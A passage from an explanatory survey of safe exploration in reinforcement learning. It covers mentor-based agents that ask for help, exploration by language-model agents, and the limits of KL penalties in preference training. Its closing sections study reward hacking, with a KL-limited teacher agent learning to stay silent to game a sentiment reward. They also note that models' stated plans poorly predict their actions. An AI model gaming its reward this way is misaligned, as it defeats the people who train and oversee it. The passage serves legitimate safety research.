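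In one simulated driving task, an agent without a safety critic had an average cost (the measure of harm) of 9.50 and a reward of 6.20. A conservative critic lowered the cost to 5.57 but also lowered the reward to 5.48. The new critic recovered the lost reward, reaching 6.38, with a slightly higher cost of 6.01. All the methods exceeded the task's listed limit of 5, so the new critic improves the trade-off between reward and harm but doesn't make exploration safe.

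### What the guarantees assume

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, point out that without prior knowledge no algorithm can guarantee the safety of even the first step. ActSafe and SOOPER both need a safe starting policy. Engineers can often supply one, as with the race car, but it has to be safe in the real environment, not just in the simulator that produced it. When the agent's initial knowledge isn't good enough, somebody else has to keep it safe for a while, as the 200,000 unpenalised steps in ActSafe's image-based tests show.

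The methods also need a measure of how far results from one action generalise to another. Roderick and colleagues illustrate this with a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. Their algorithm takes as input a measure of how similar any two actions are. It plans an optimistic route to the goal, and if it can't yet establish that the route is safe, it tries similar actions already established as safe.

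If the measure is wrong, practice gives false confidence. The mopping robot relied on the designer's claim that one step in speed adds at most 0.05 to the accident probability. That is plausible for speed but not for the position of the mop, since moving it by a centimetre can put it in the outlet. The designer could allow for larger jumps, but if a single step might add more than 0.1, no amount of practice at speed 1 would let the robot try speed 2.

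The model's margins must also be well calibrated, meaning that the true environment lies within them with the stated probability. As and colleagues can prove this for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, if the designer knows a limit on how complex the environment is. For neural networks, ActSafe and SOOPER measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their tests, but networks that share training data can also share errors, which makes the margin too narrow.

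Rare disasters make all these requirements harder to meet. To be 95 percent confident from direct trials that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 runs, an agent needs about 30,000 runs without one. Roderick and colleagues warn against limiting only the risk at each step, because such risks add up. Their guarantee therefore covers the agent's whole lifetime.

Finally, the agent needs a source of information about what counts as harm. ActSafe assumes a known cost function. Roderick and colleagues' agent is given in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, but it must learn which ones lead to danger later. In Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues' slides on *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a signal when it reaches a bad ending, but none at the dead ends that come before it.

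This requirement fails for a catastrophe that nobody listed. Suppose the cost function counts only collisions, and the robot considers a faster way of mopping that would flood the server room. Flooding adds nothing to that function in any model of the environment, so even the most pessimistic estimate of the harm is zero. More data would not help, because the function would still return zero after the flood. The robot's margins might correctly describe where the water would go and still not affect its choice.

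A safe starting policy only partly helps. If it came from professional cleaners, it probably avoids flooding the server room, whether or not anyone listed that as a harm. But the agent can depart from it as long as the listed costs stay within the budget. In SOOPER, the cautious policy takes over only when the estimated cost gets too high.

Moldovan and Abbeel's condition covers some catastrophes that the designer didn't list, because it rules out anything likely to keep the agent from getting home, provided the agent's model includes that possibility. But it would allow a robot to flood the server room if the robot could still drive back to its charger. The designer could define "home" to include the condition of the whole office, but then the robot would also have to avoid minor damage, such as breaking a mug.

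SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty happens to give some protection against unlisted harms. It raises the estimated harm of unfamiliar actions, so the cautious policy may take over before the robot tries the new way of mopping. The protection fades as the model improves, because a flood the robot can predict accurately carries no uncertainty penalty. An agent that defers to a mentor in unfamiliar situations doesn't need a list of harms if the mentor recognises the danger.

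## Asking a mentor instead of trying

When a mistake is final, an agent on its own can't guarantee a good result, whether or not it tries an untested action. With a mentor, the agent can learn which actions are safe without trying them. In "Heaven or Hell", for example, one question is enough if the mentor knows the right action.

The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues distinguish a supervisor who blocks risky actions from a mentor who chooses actions when the agent asks. They prefer a supervisor when that person can see the risk in time, because this interferes least with an otherwise successful agent, but they doubt that people can do so in complex environments. For example, a cleaner asked to approve a list of four hundred valve settings may not notice that they would flood the server room. The same cleaner would never set the valves that way in their own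 work, so the agent is safer asking what the cleaner would do.

In a small environment, the agent could restrict itself to actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Cohen and Hutter point out that this rule fails in a complex environment, where the agent rarely meets the same state twice. If the environment also changes over time, an action that was safe for the mentor last year may be dangerous now. The agent therefore has to generalise from what it has seen, and it needs a rule for when to ask the mentor.

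### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent reasons with world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about the environment, which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent starts with a probability for each world-model and updates it as evidence comes in. It does the same for a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy, but learns about those only when the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

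1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
2. It calculates what each policy is worth in every world-model it has kept, and takes the lowest figure. The policy for which this figure is highest is its pessimistic policy, and the figure is its pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its pessimistic policy.

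Suppose the agent knows that the first lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and has three world-models for the second lever. Values are scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1.

| World-model | Probability | Value of the first lever | Value of the second lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the second lever always pays 1 | 70% | 0.5 | 1 |
| B: the second lever always pays 0.6 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
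| C: one pull of the second lever ends all reward | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.9, the agent keeps A and B, which together have 95 percent of the probability, and ignores C. The second lever's worst-case value is then 0.6, so the agent pulls it. With β = 0.96, the agent must also keep C, which lowers the worst-case value to 0, so it stays with the first lever. An agent that weighted all three models by their probabilities would value the second lever at 0.85 and pull it, accepting a 5 percent chance of ruin.

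The cautious agent with β = 0.96 can still learn about the second lever by asking the mentor. Suppose it thinks the mentor is equally likely to favour either lever, and its random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2. If it draws model A and a mentor who pulls the second lever, the mentor's policy exceeds the pessimistic value by 0.5. The agent asks if the margin is smaller than that, which happens a quarter of the time. With model B the difference is only 0.1, so the agent asks 5 percent of the time. Overall, it asks with a probability of about 9 percent at each step. If the mentor then pulls the second lever and receives 1, this rules out B and C, and the agent pulls that lever itself from then on. If the mentor pulls the first lever, the agent concludes that it has nothing to gain by asking and does not pull the second lever.

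### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event for the first time. Let E be an event that has not happened yet. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that no action of its own choosing brings about the first occurrence of E is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true environment μ. The constant c_E is the initial probability of a second, "doomsday" world-model, divided by w(μ). The doomsday model matches the true environment until E happens, then gives zero reward forever.

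As long as E hasn't happened, both models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the doomsday model, in which any action that causes E has a value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action, or asks the mentor if every action has a pessimistic value of zero. The theorem on asymptotically optimal agents uses a similar pair of environments, but there the untried action might bring paradise, so the agent has to try it.

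The proof requires that a program can check, within set limits on time and memory, whether an action causes E. The agent must also consider every world-model that a program can run within related limits, and these must include the true environment. But the designer doesn't have to describe E. If nobody has ever flooded the server room, a high enough β makes the agent unlikely to flood it, even though nobody listed flooding as a harm.

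How high β has to be depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 1 percent to the true environment and a tenth of that to the doomsday model. To keep the chance of causing E below 5 percent, the designer needs β = 0.99995. At β = 0.99 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone first, so that the true environment becomes more probable before the agent takes over. If its probability rises to 50 percent, β = 0.9975 is enough.

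The theorem covers harmless events as well as harmful ones. A β that prevents floods may also prevent the agent from mopping with a newly bought mop, since that is unprecedented too. Unlike the agent with the dogmatic prior, this one can learn that an event is harmless. If the mentor uses the new mop once and reward continues, the agent discards the doomsday model for new mops. Likewise, a mentor who floods the server room once without any loss of reward removes the protection against floods.

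Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of a pessimistic agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the mentor's true policy and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. They prove nothing about how long this takes.

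This generality requires a lot of computation. The agent has to update a vast number of world-models and find the best policy against the worst of them, which is feasible only when the class of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the ideal agent's safety, but they don't prove it.

### Mentee and the value of information

Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor, has a different reason for asking: it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor. When it acts alone, it weights all its world-models by their probabilities and maximises expected reward, with no added pessimism.

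Cohen and colleagues measure learning by information gain, which is how far the agent's beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy shift after new evidence. For every length m, Mentee estimates how much it would learn from m steps in which the mentor acts. Its probability of asking is

$$\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where V_{m,k} is the gain that it expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant that the designer sets. (At the start, the sum leaves out steps before the first.) The weights add up to 1, with half of the total on single steps and a sixth on stretches of two. Estimates from recent steps count too, which keeps the probability of asking high enough for a whole stretch of mentoring to take place.

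Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. By then it accurately predicts what the mentor's policy would earn. If its own policy kept earning less, it would detect this and change its policy, so its performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

Cohen and colleagues tested a computable approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while a trap gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked its mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

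The comparison favours Mentee, because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. All the agents initially considered each square equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An agent with that belief that weighs expected reward would avoid unknown squares, but the rival agents' exploration rules made them enter anyway. The experiment also showed a drawback of asking, since the mentor led Mentee away from dispensers and Mentee was slow to return.

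Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Cohen and Hutter's agent reduces that risk by judging its own plans by their worst case.

### Regret bounds for finite environments

The theorem on precedent covers every step the pessimistic agent takes, but for both agents the results on reward and on the rate of asking hold only in the long run. Agents using earlier algorithms asked for help when, for example, a very low reward was likely or no known state resembled the current one. According to Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), nobody had proved a regret bound for such an agent in environments with traps. Kosoy proves one when the true environment is one of finitely many candidate Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states.

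As Cohen and colleagues describe it, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The mentor must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one, but can otherwise be mediocre. If the mentor takes the best action on one visit in a hundred, the agent will see it after asking the mentor a hundred times in that state, on average, and can then take it every time. The agent can therefore approach the best achievable reward, even if the mentor earns less.

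If there are finitely many states, the agent can in principle ask the mentor about every one. Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and object that the same state never appears twice in the real world.

### Avoiding catastrophe over many rounds

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows for infinitely many possible situations and at first considers only safety. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

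When payoffs are multiplied across rounds, small risks compound. Over 1,000 rounds, a mentor with a payoff of 0.99999 in each round has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while an agent with a payoff of 0.999 has a 37 percent chance. Their payoffs differ by only about 0.001 per round, but the regret is 0.62. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

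The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It has to rely on the mentor's answers in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation x by n numbers and assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here μ is the payoff, πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. Using the mentor's action for x′ in a different situation x therefore changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

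This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof describes each situation by a single number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into sections. In every section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. Each mistake has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is half that. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong, so it makes roughly 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about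 1 in 77,000.

To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension. For policies that choose between two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension grows without limit. The positive result requires either that it is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a small region, or that a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite.

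Their algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a rule for when to ask the mentor. Hedge gives a weight to each candidate for the mentor's policy and lowers the weights of candidates that contradict the mentor's answers. The agent asks in a small random share of rounds to get answers to learn from. In the other rounds, it picks a candidate policy, which recommends an action. Among the earlier situations in which the agent asked because they were unfamiliar, it then finds the one most similar to the current situation where the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are too different, the agent asks again. It therefore always asks instead of taking an action that the mentor has never demonstrated, even in familiar surroundings.

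Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the rule for asking limits how dangerous each one can be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)). The total risk falls in a longer run because the agent sets a stricter threshold for asking when T is larger. With n = 1 and a million rounds, it asks whenever the nearest suitable situation is more than 0.0001 away.

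### Earning reward where there are traps

An agent can avoid catastrophe without getting any work done. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in environments with traps and no resets, while asking its mentor for help less and less often. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can.

They split the agent's regret, measured against a mentor who starts in the same state, into two parts:

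$$\Big(\sum_t r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\Big)+\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where r is the reward, sₜᵐ the mentor's state at step t, sₜ the agent's state and aₜ its action. (Each sum stands for its average over chance events.) The first part measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the second how much worse its actions are in the states it has reached. After a crash on the first day, an agent that does whatever the mentor would do in a wrecked car adds nothing more to the second part, but the first keeps growing.

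To limit the first part, Plaut and colleagues reuse their results on catastrophe. They let the payoffs stand for transition probabilities, so that avoiding catastrophe means ending up about as well placed as the mentor's actions would have left the agent. They prove that the regret in reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret from the safety problem, when one adds up the payoffs instead of multiplying them. In the 2025 version, that regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret in reward grows as

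$$T\cdot T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}=T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The limit on the number of questions grows at the same rate. Both grow more slowly than T, but only slightly more slowly when n is large, as this table shows (again ignoring constants and logarithms).

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 3/4 = 0.75 | 21/22 ≈ 0.955 |
| Growth term at a million steps | about 32,000 | about 534,000 |
| As a share of all steps | 3% | 53% |
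| Factor by which T must grow to halve that share | 16 | about 4.2 million |

The guarantee weakens because the agent has to ask about situations throughout the space of possibilities. If answers are spaced 0.1 apart, about ten cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs about ten billion answers. A camera image has thousands of dimensions unless someone finds a much shorter way to describe it. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

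### What the mentor and the agent must be able to do

These guarantees all compare the agent with the mentor or rely on the mentor's choices, so they are of little use if the mentor is dangerous. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and say that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The mentor must also be safe in situations it didn't choose. For example, a good driver might have to take over halfway through a skid, which good drivers seldom get into themselves.

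The mentor must also answer in time. In all of these models, the mentor acts in the same step that the agent asks. But a car at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if its driver needs two seconds to take over, and whatever the car does in those two seconds may be an untested action. The assumption of an immediate response is more plausible for a surgical robot that can safely pause than for a car that can't.

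The agent must recognise when it needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. In their example, a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent whose description of the X-ray treated size as a single scale would mistake the two spots for similar and wouldn't ask. Small error rates matter because an agent meets many unfamiliar situations. A detector that misses one in a hundred has about a 95 percent chance of missing at least one in 300.

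The Bayesian agents don't measure similarity, but they need the true environment to be among their hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter meet this requirement by including enormously many world-models, which is why nobody can run their agent. A practical version with fewer models might leave out the true one, along with the doomsday models that make the agent cautious.

### Held to the mentor's standard

An agent can match its mentor and still do badly. Suppose the second lever would give a reward of 1 every time, but the mentor never pulls it out of habit. An agent that also pulls only the first lever has zero regret compared with the mentor, but misses out on a total reward of 500 over a thousand steps. Kosoy excludes this case by requiring that the mentor sometimes take the best action. Plaut and colleagues' agent would never discover its loss, because it learns only from the mentor's answers and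 ignores rewards.

The agents that Cohen and his co-authors describe learn from rewards, so they can surpass their mentors. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a coin at every step to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5. However high the agent's pessimism β is, it chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run. It can do this because the mentor has often demonstrated both actions. If the mentor would never take some action, and a program can check this within the set limits, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take it either.

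Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 would still modestly outperform a human mentor. They believe that people very often overlook patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what those people have seen, and that the agent could use them. But the theorem on precedent may guarantee nothing at β = 0.99. The designer in the earlier example needed β = 0.99995. At that level the agent can rely only on patterns that are about 99.995 percent certain, and people probably overlook far fewer of those.

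## Whether language-model agents explore optimistically

In many current AI agents, a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, reads a description of the task and a record of events so far, then writes the next action. It doesn't choose actions by comparing Q-values. It has no table of starting values that a designer could set to 10, and no count of tries that determines a margin of error.

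Such an agent can still take untested actions, both in use and during training. In use, the model's weights stay fixed, but the model can respond to the results in its record. During training, the model produces many answers or actions, and developers score them and adjust the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A model may explore a lot in training and very little in use.

### Choosing among options in use

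The first systematic evidence suggested that language models do not explore optimistically. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a text version of the gambling-machine problem. In the main version, one of five buttons paid on 60 percent of presses and the others on 40 percent. With the simplest prompt, in more than 60 percent of its 500-round runs, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then stopped choosing it.

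GPT-4 behaved much like a greedy agent that tries every button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40 percent of the time. If any of the other four buttons gives a reward on its first press, that button's average stays above zero from then on, so the greedy agent never returns to the best one, whereas UCB1 eventually would. The probability that the greedy agent abandons the best button in this way is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35 percent.

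The only set-up that led to satisfactory exploration combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a precomputed average for each button, and an instruction to reason step by step. The same set-up failed when GPT-4 had to calculate the averages from the raw record.

Results from 2025 were more mixed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) still found that models chose greedily and did not always act on their own correct reasoning. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models that reason before answering explored as purposefully as people when the rewards stayed the same, but not when the rewards changed over time.

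Some models from 2026 match UCB1 when the options have meaningless names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose repeatedly among three options with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The table shows the models' regret when the task was to recommend clothing and the rewards contained no noise. Regret ranges from 0, if the model always took the best option, to 1, if it always took the worst. UCB1, which doesn't use the names, scored 0.15.

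| Model | Random strings as names | "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", correctly assigned | The same names with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With only ten runs per condition, small differences mean little, but the names had a very large effect on Qwen3 and OLMo. Both models also explored much more when the rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models expect rewards on a positive scale. If so, this extra exploration resembles the effect of optimistic initialization.

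Extended reasoning helps models draw conclusions more than it helps them decide what to test. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a game with four buttons, one of which showed red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. Players sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to identify the 90 percent button. People and the best models succeeded about 61 percent of the time, while a perfect player would have succeeded 67.8 percent of the time. Extended reasoning cut the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled less well than people. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 picked its samples almost regardless of the evidence, whereas the best strategy was to keep testing the most likely button, so its problem was not a lack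 of variety.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested newer models on a simulated search for good proteins. Each model could make 60 noisy measurements, either of new candidates or of ones it had already measured. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies used 24 to 38 percent of their measurements for repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75 percent, DeepSeek V3.1 91 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol was closer to the scripts at 44 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too little, at 14 percent. All five models ended up with a worse candidate than any of the scripts did.

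On one set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per search. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition and led DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick much better candidates, while a summary of past measurements made little difference. The models apparently repeated themselves because they ran out of new ideas that would work. Most of them ran with little or no reasoning, so they may be capable of more than the experiment showed.

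Under-exploration therefore persists in some recent models, but not all. It also appears when the options are other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents could delegate work to either of two peers over 50 rounds. They usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one.

An agent that explores too little isn't necessarily cautious. When the names were swapped, OLMo kept choosing the worst option because its name suggested it was the best. This is closer to overestimation than to optimism, because the model was acting on a confident guess rather than trying to learn more. For the same reason, a cleaning agent might run an untested command that floods the building if it is called "quick clean", but avoid one called "flood building". Such prior knowledge can help an agent avoid many dangerous trials, but only when the names and descriptions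 are accurate.

None of these experiments included an option that ended the game, so they measure how readily models try things, not how well they recognise danger. A supervisor also can't rely on what a model writes about its plans. In biochemical tasks, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found little or no correlation between a model's stated intention to explore and how much information its actions gained.

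### Rewards for exploring in training

Developers have a practical reason to encourage exploration in training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a model learning to reason often gets a reward only for a correct final answer, and that the chance of reaching one by luck falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right with a probability of 0.8 solves the whole problem about 1 percent of the time, and a model that never solves it gets no reward to learn from.

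The main remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its choices instead of settling on one. This is closer to random exploration than to optimism, because the bonus doesn't depend on how much is known about an answer.

Novelty bonuses are more directed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent that looks up passages to answer questions. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 if no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved the same set of passages. Training without the bonus expanded the agent's abilities more, so the bonus didn't appear necessary. However, a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps, and the agent already varied its searches a good deal.

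Reinforcement learning can make a language model more or less exploratory even without such a bonus. Schmied and colleagues found that training models on gambling-machine problems and tic-tac-toe increased exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), training on ordinary tasks reduced it. After that training, Qwen3-4B reached 18.8 percent of the exploration checkpoints in new environments it was free to explore, down from 28.5 percent. One plausible reason is that exploring leads to more reward in a gambling-machine problem, while a model rewarded only for finishing tasks learns to go straight for the goal.

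### Optimism and pessimism with a change of sign

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to raise its score while staying close to a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage. For a given prompt, it maximises

$$J(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

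where r(y) is the score of answer y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

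The penalty works like pessimism about unfamiliar answers. If the reference model gives an answer one time in a million, that answer must outscore the alternatives by about 13.8β before the trained model will give it half the time. If the reference model never gives the answer, the trained model won't give it either, however high it scores.

The penalty doesn't correct the scores themselves, which can be almost arbitrary for answers that nobody has compared. Optimism or pessimism about the scores would normally require margins of error, which are hard to calculate for neural networks. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the calculation by choosing the reward function as follows:

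$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\Big\{\ell(r,D)-s\,\alpha\,\max_{\pi}J(r,\pi)\Big\}$$

Here ℓ(r,D) measures how badly the reward function r fits the recorded comparisons D, and α is a positive constant. The last term is the highest value a model could achieve if r were correct. The sign s is +1 when people can compare new answers during training, which makes the method favour reward functions for which this value is high. When the developers have only old comparisons, s is −1 and the method favours reward functions for which it is low.

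Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Both score a familiar answer 0, but the first scores an unfamiliar answer 2 and the second scores it −2. The reference model produces the unfamiliar answer 1 percent of the time, and β is 1. The highest achievable value is then about 0.06 under the first function and −0.01 under the second. With s = +1, the method picks the first function, and the trained model produces the unfamiliar answer 6.9 percent of the time. With s = −1, it picks the second, and the trained model produces that answer 0.14 percent of the time.

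In practice, Mei and colleagues rearrange the formula into a term that acts directly on the language model, so the method never computes these reward functions. The term pushes the model away from a fixed set of typical answers (s = +1) or towards them (s = −1). They prove regret bounds for simple, linear reward functions and report better results than existing methods on summarisation and question answering. They note that Xie and colleagues independently analysed a similar optimistic algorithm, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), in 2024.

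Adding a bonus for uncertainty does little harm when the only consequence of an odd answer is that a rater dislikes it, but it is riskier when the answer is a command that a live computer carries out.

### Overrated answers

A reward model usually learns from answers that resemble those of the base model, which is the model the penalty keeps the trained model close to. Training then searches for high scores among far more answers than people have compared, which recreates maximization bias. Unlike an agent that pulls a disappointing lever, the language model gets no correction, because the reward model that made the error also scores the result.

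*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect. They used one reward function as the "real" one and trained the model on a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base model's answers. As training moved the model further from the base model, the real reward followed a curve that bends downwards, so beyond some point more optimization made the answers worse.

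Developers can make the reward model more cautious with a novelty penalty, as in *From Curiosity to Caution*, but they more often rely on the KL penalty. Like the penalties used in offline learning, the KL penalty depends on how rare an action is, not on how harmful it is.

### What the penalty cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty can fail even when the base model imitates people who would never do harm. The penalty keeps the agent close to the base model, but safety depends on how close it stays to the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action. The base model has been trained on a limited number of examples, which can't rule the action out, so it gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the base model, but an infinite divergence from the people.

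Their theorem extends this to whole policies. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with short programs. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, then predicts that people will start maximising the agent's reward. Until that event happens, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well.

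If a hypothesis that includes the switch takes 20 more bits to describe than the original, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the original's weight. Once the event happens, an agent can therefore switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy and add only about 20 bits (14 in the natural-log units used above) to its total divergence from the imitator, however long it then runs. Cohen and Hutter's doomsday model relies on a similar pair of indistinguishable hypotheses, but there the extra hypothesis makes the agent cautious instead of giving it room to do something no person would.

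More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1. The agent's total divergence from the base model over an episode of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

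With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silence also left room for more replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model itself was likely to continue the pattern. With a budget of 10, the agent did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teaching to the budget-20 agent's 89 percent of the time and to the budget-10 agent's 85 percent of the time.

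A budget of 10 over 256 tokens lets the agent behave in a way that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰), even though it averages only about 0.04 per token. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so they advise developers to watch the total rather than the average per token.

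The experiment is small. Cohen and colleagues did three runs at the higher budget and four at the lower, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and they concede that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes it. They also didn't confirm the step that links high reward to simple policies, since silence is simple for other reasons.

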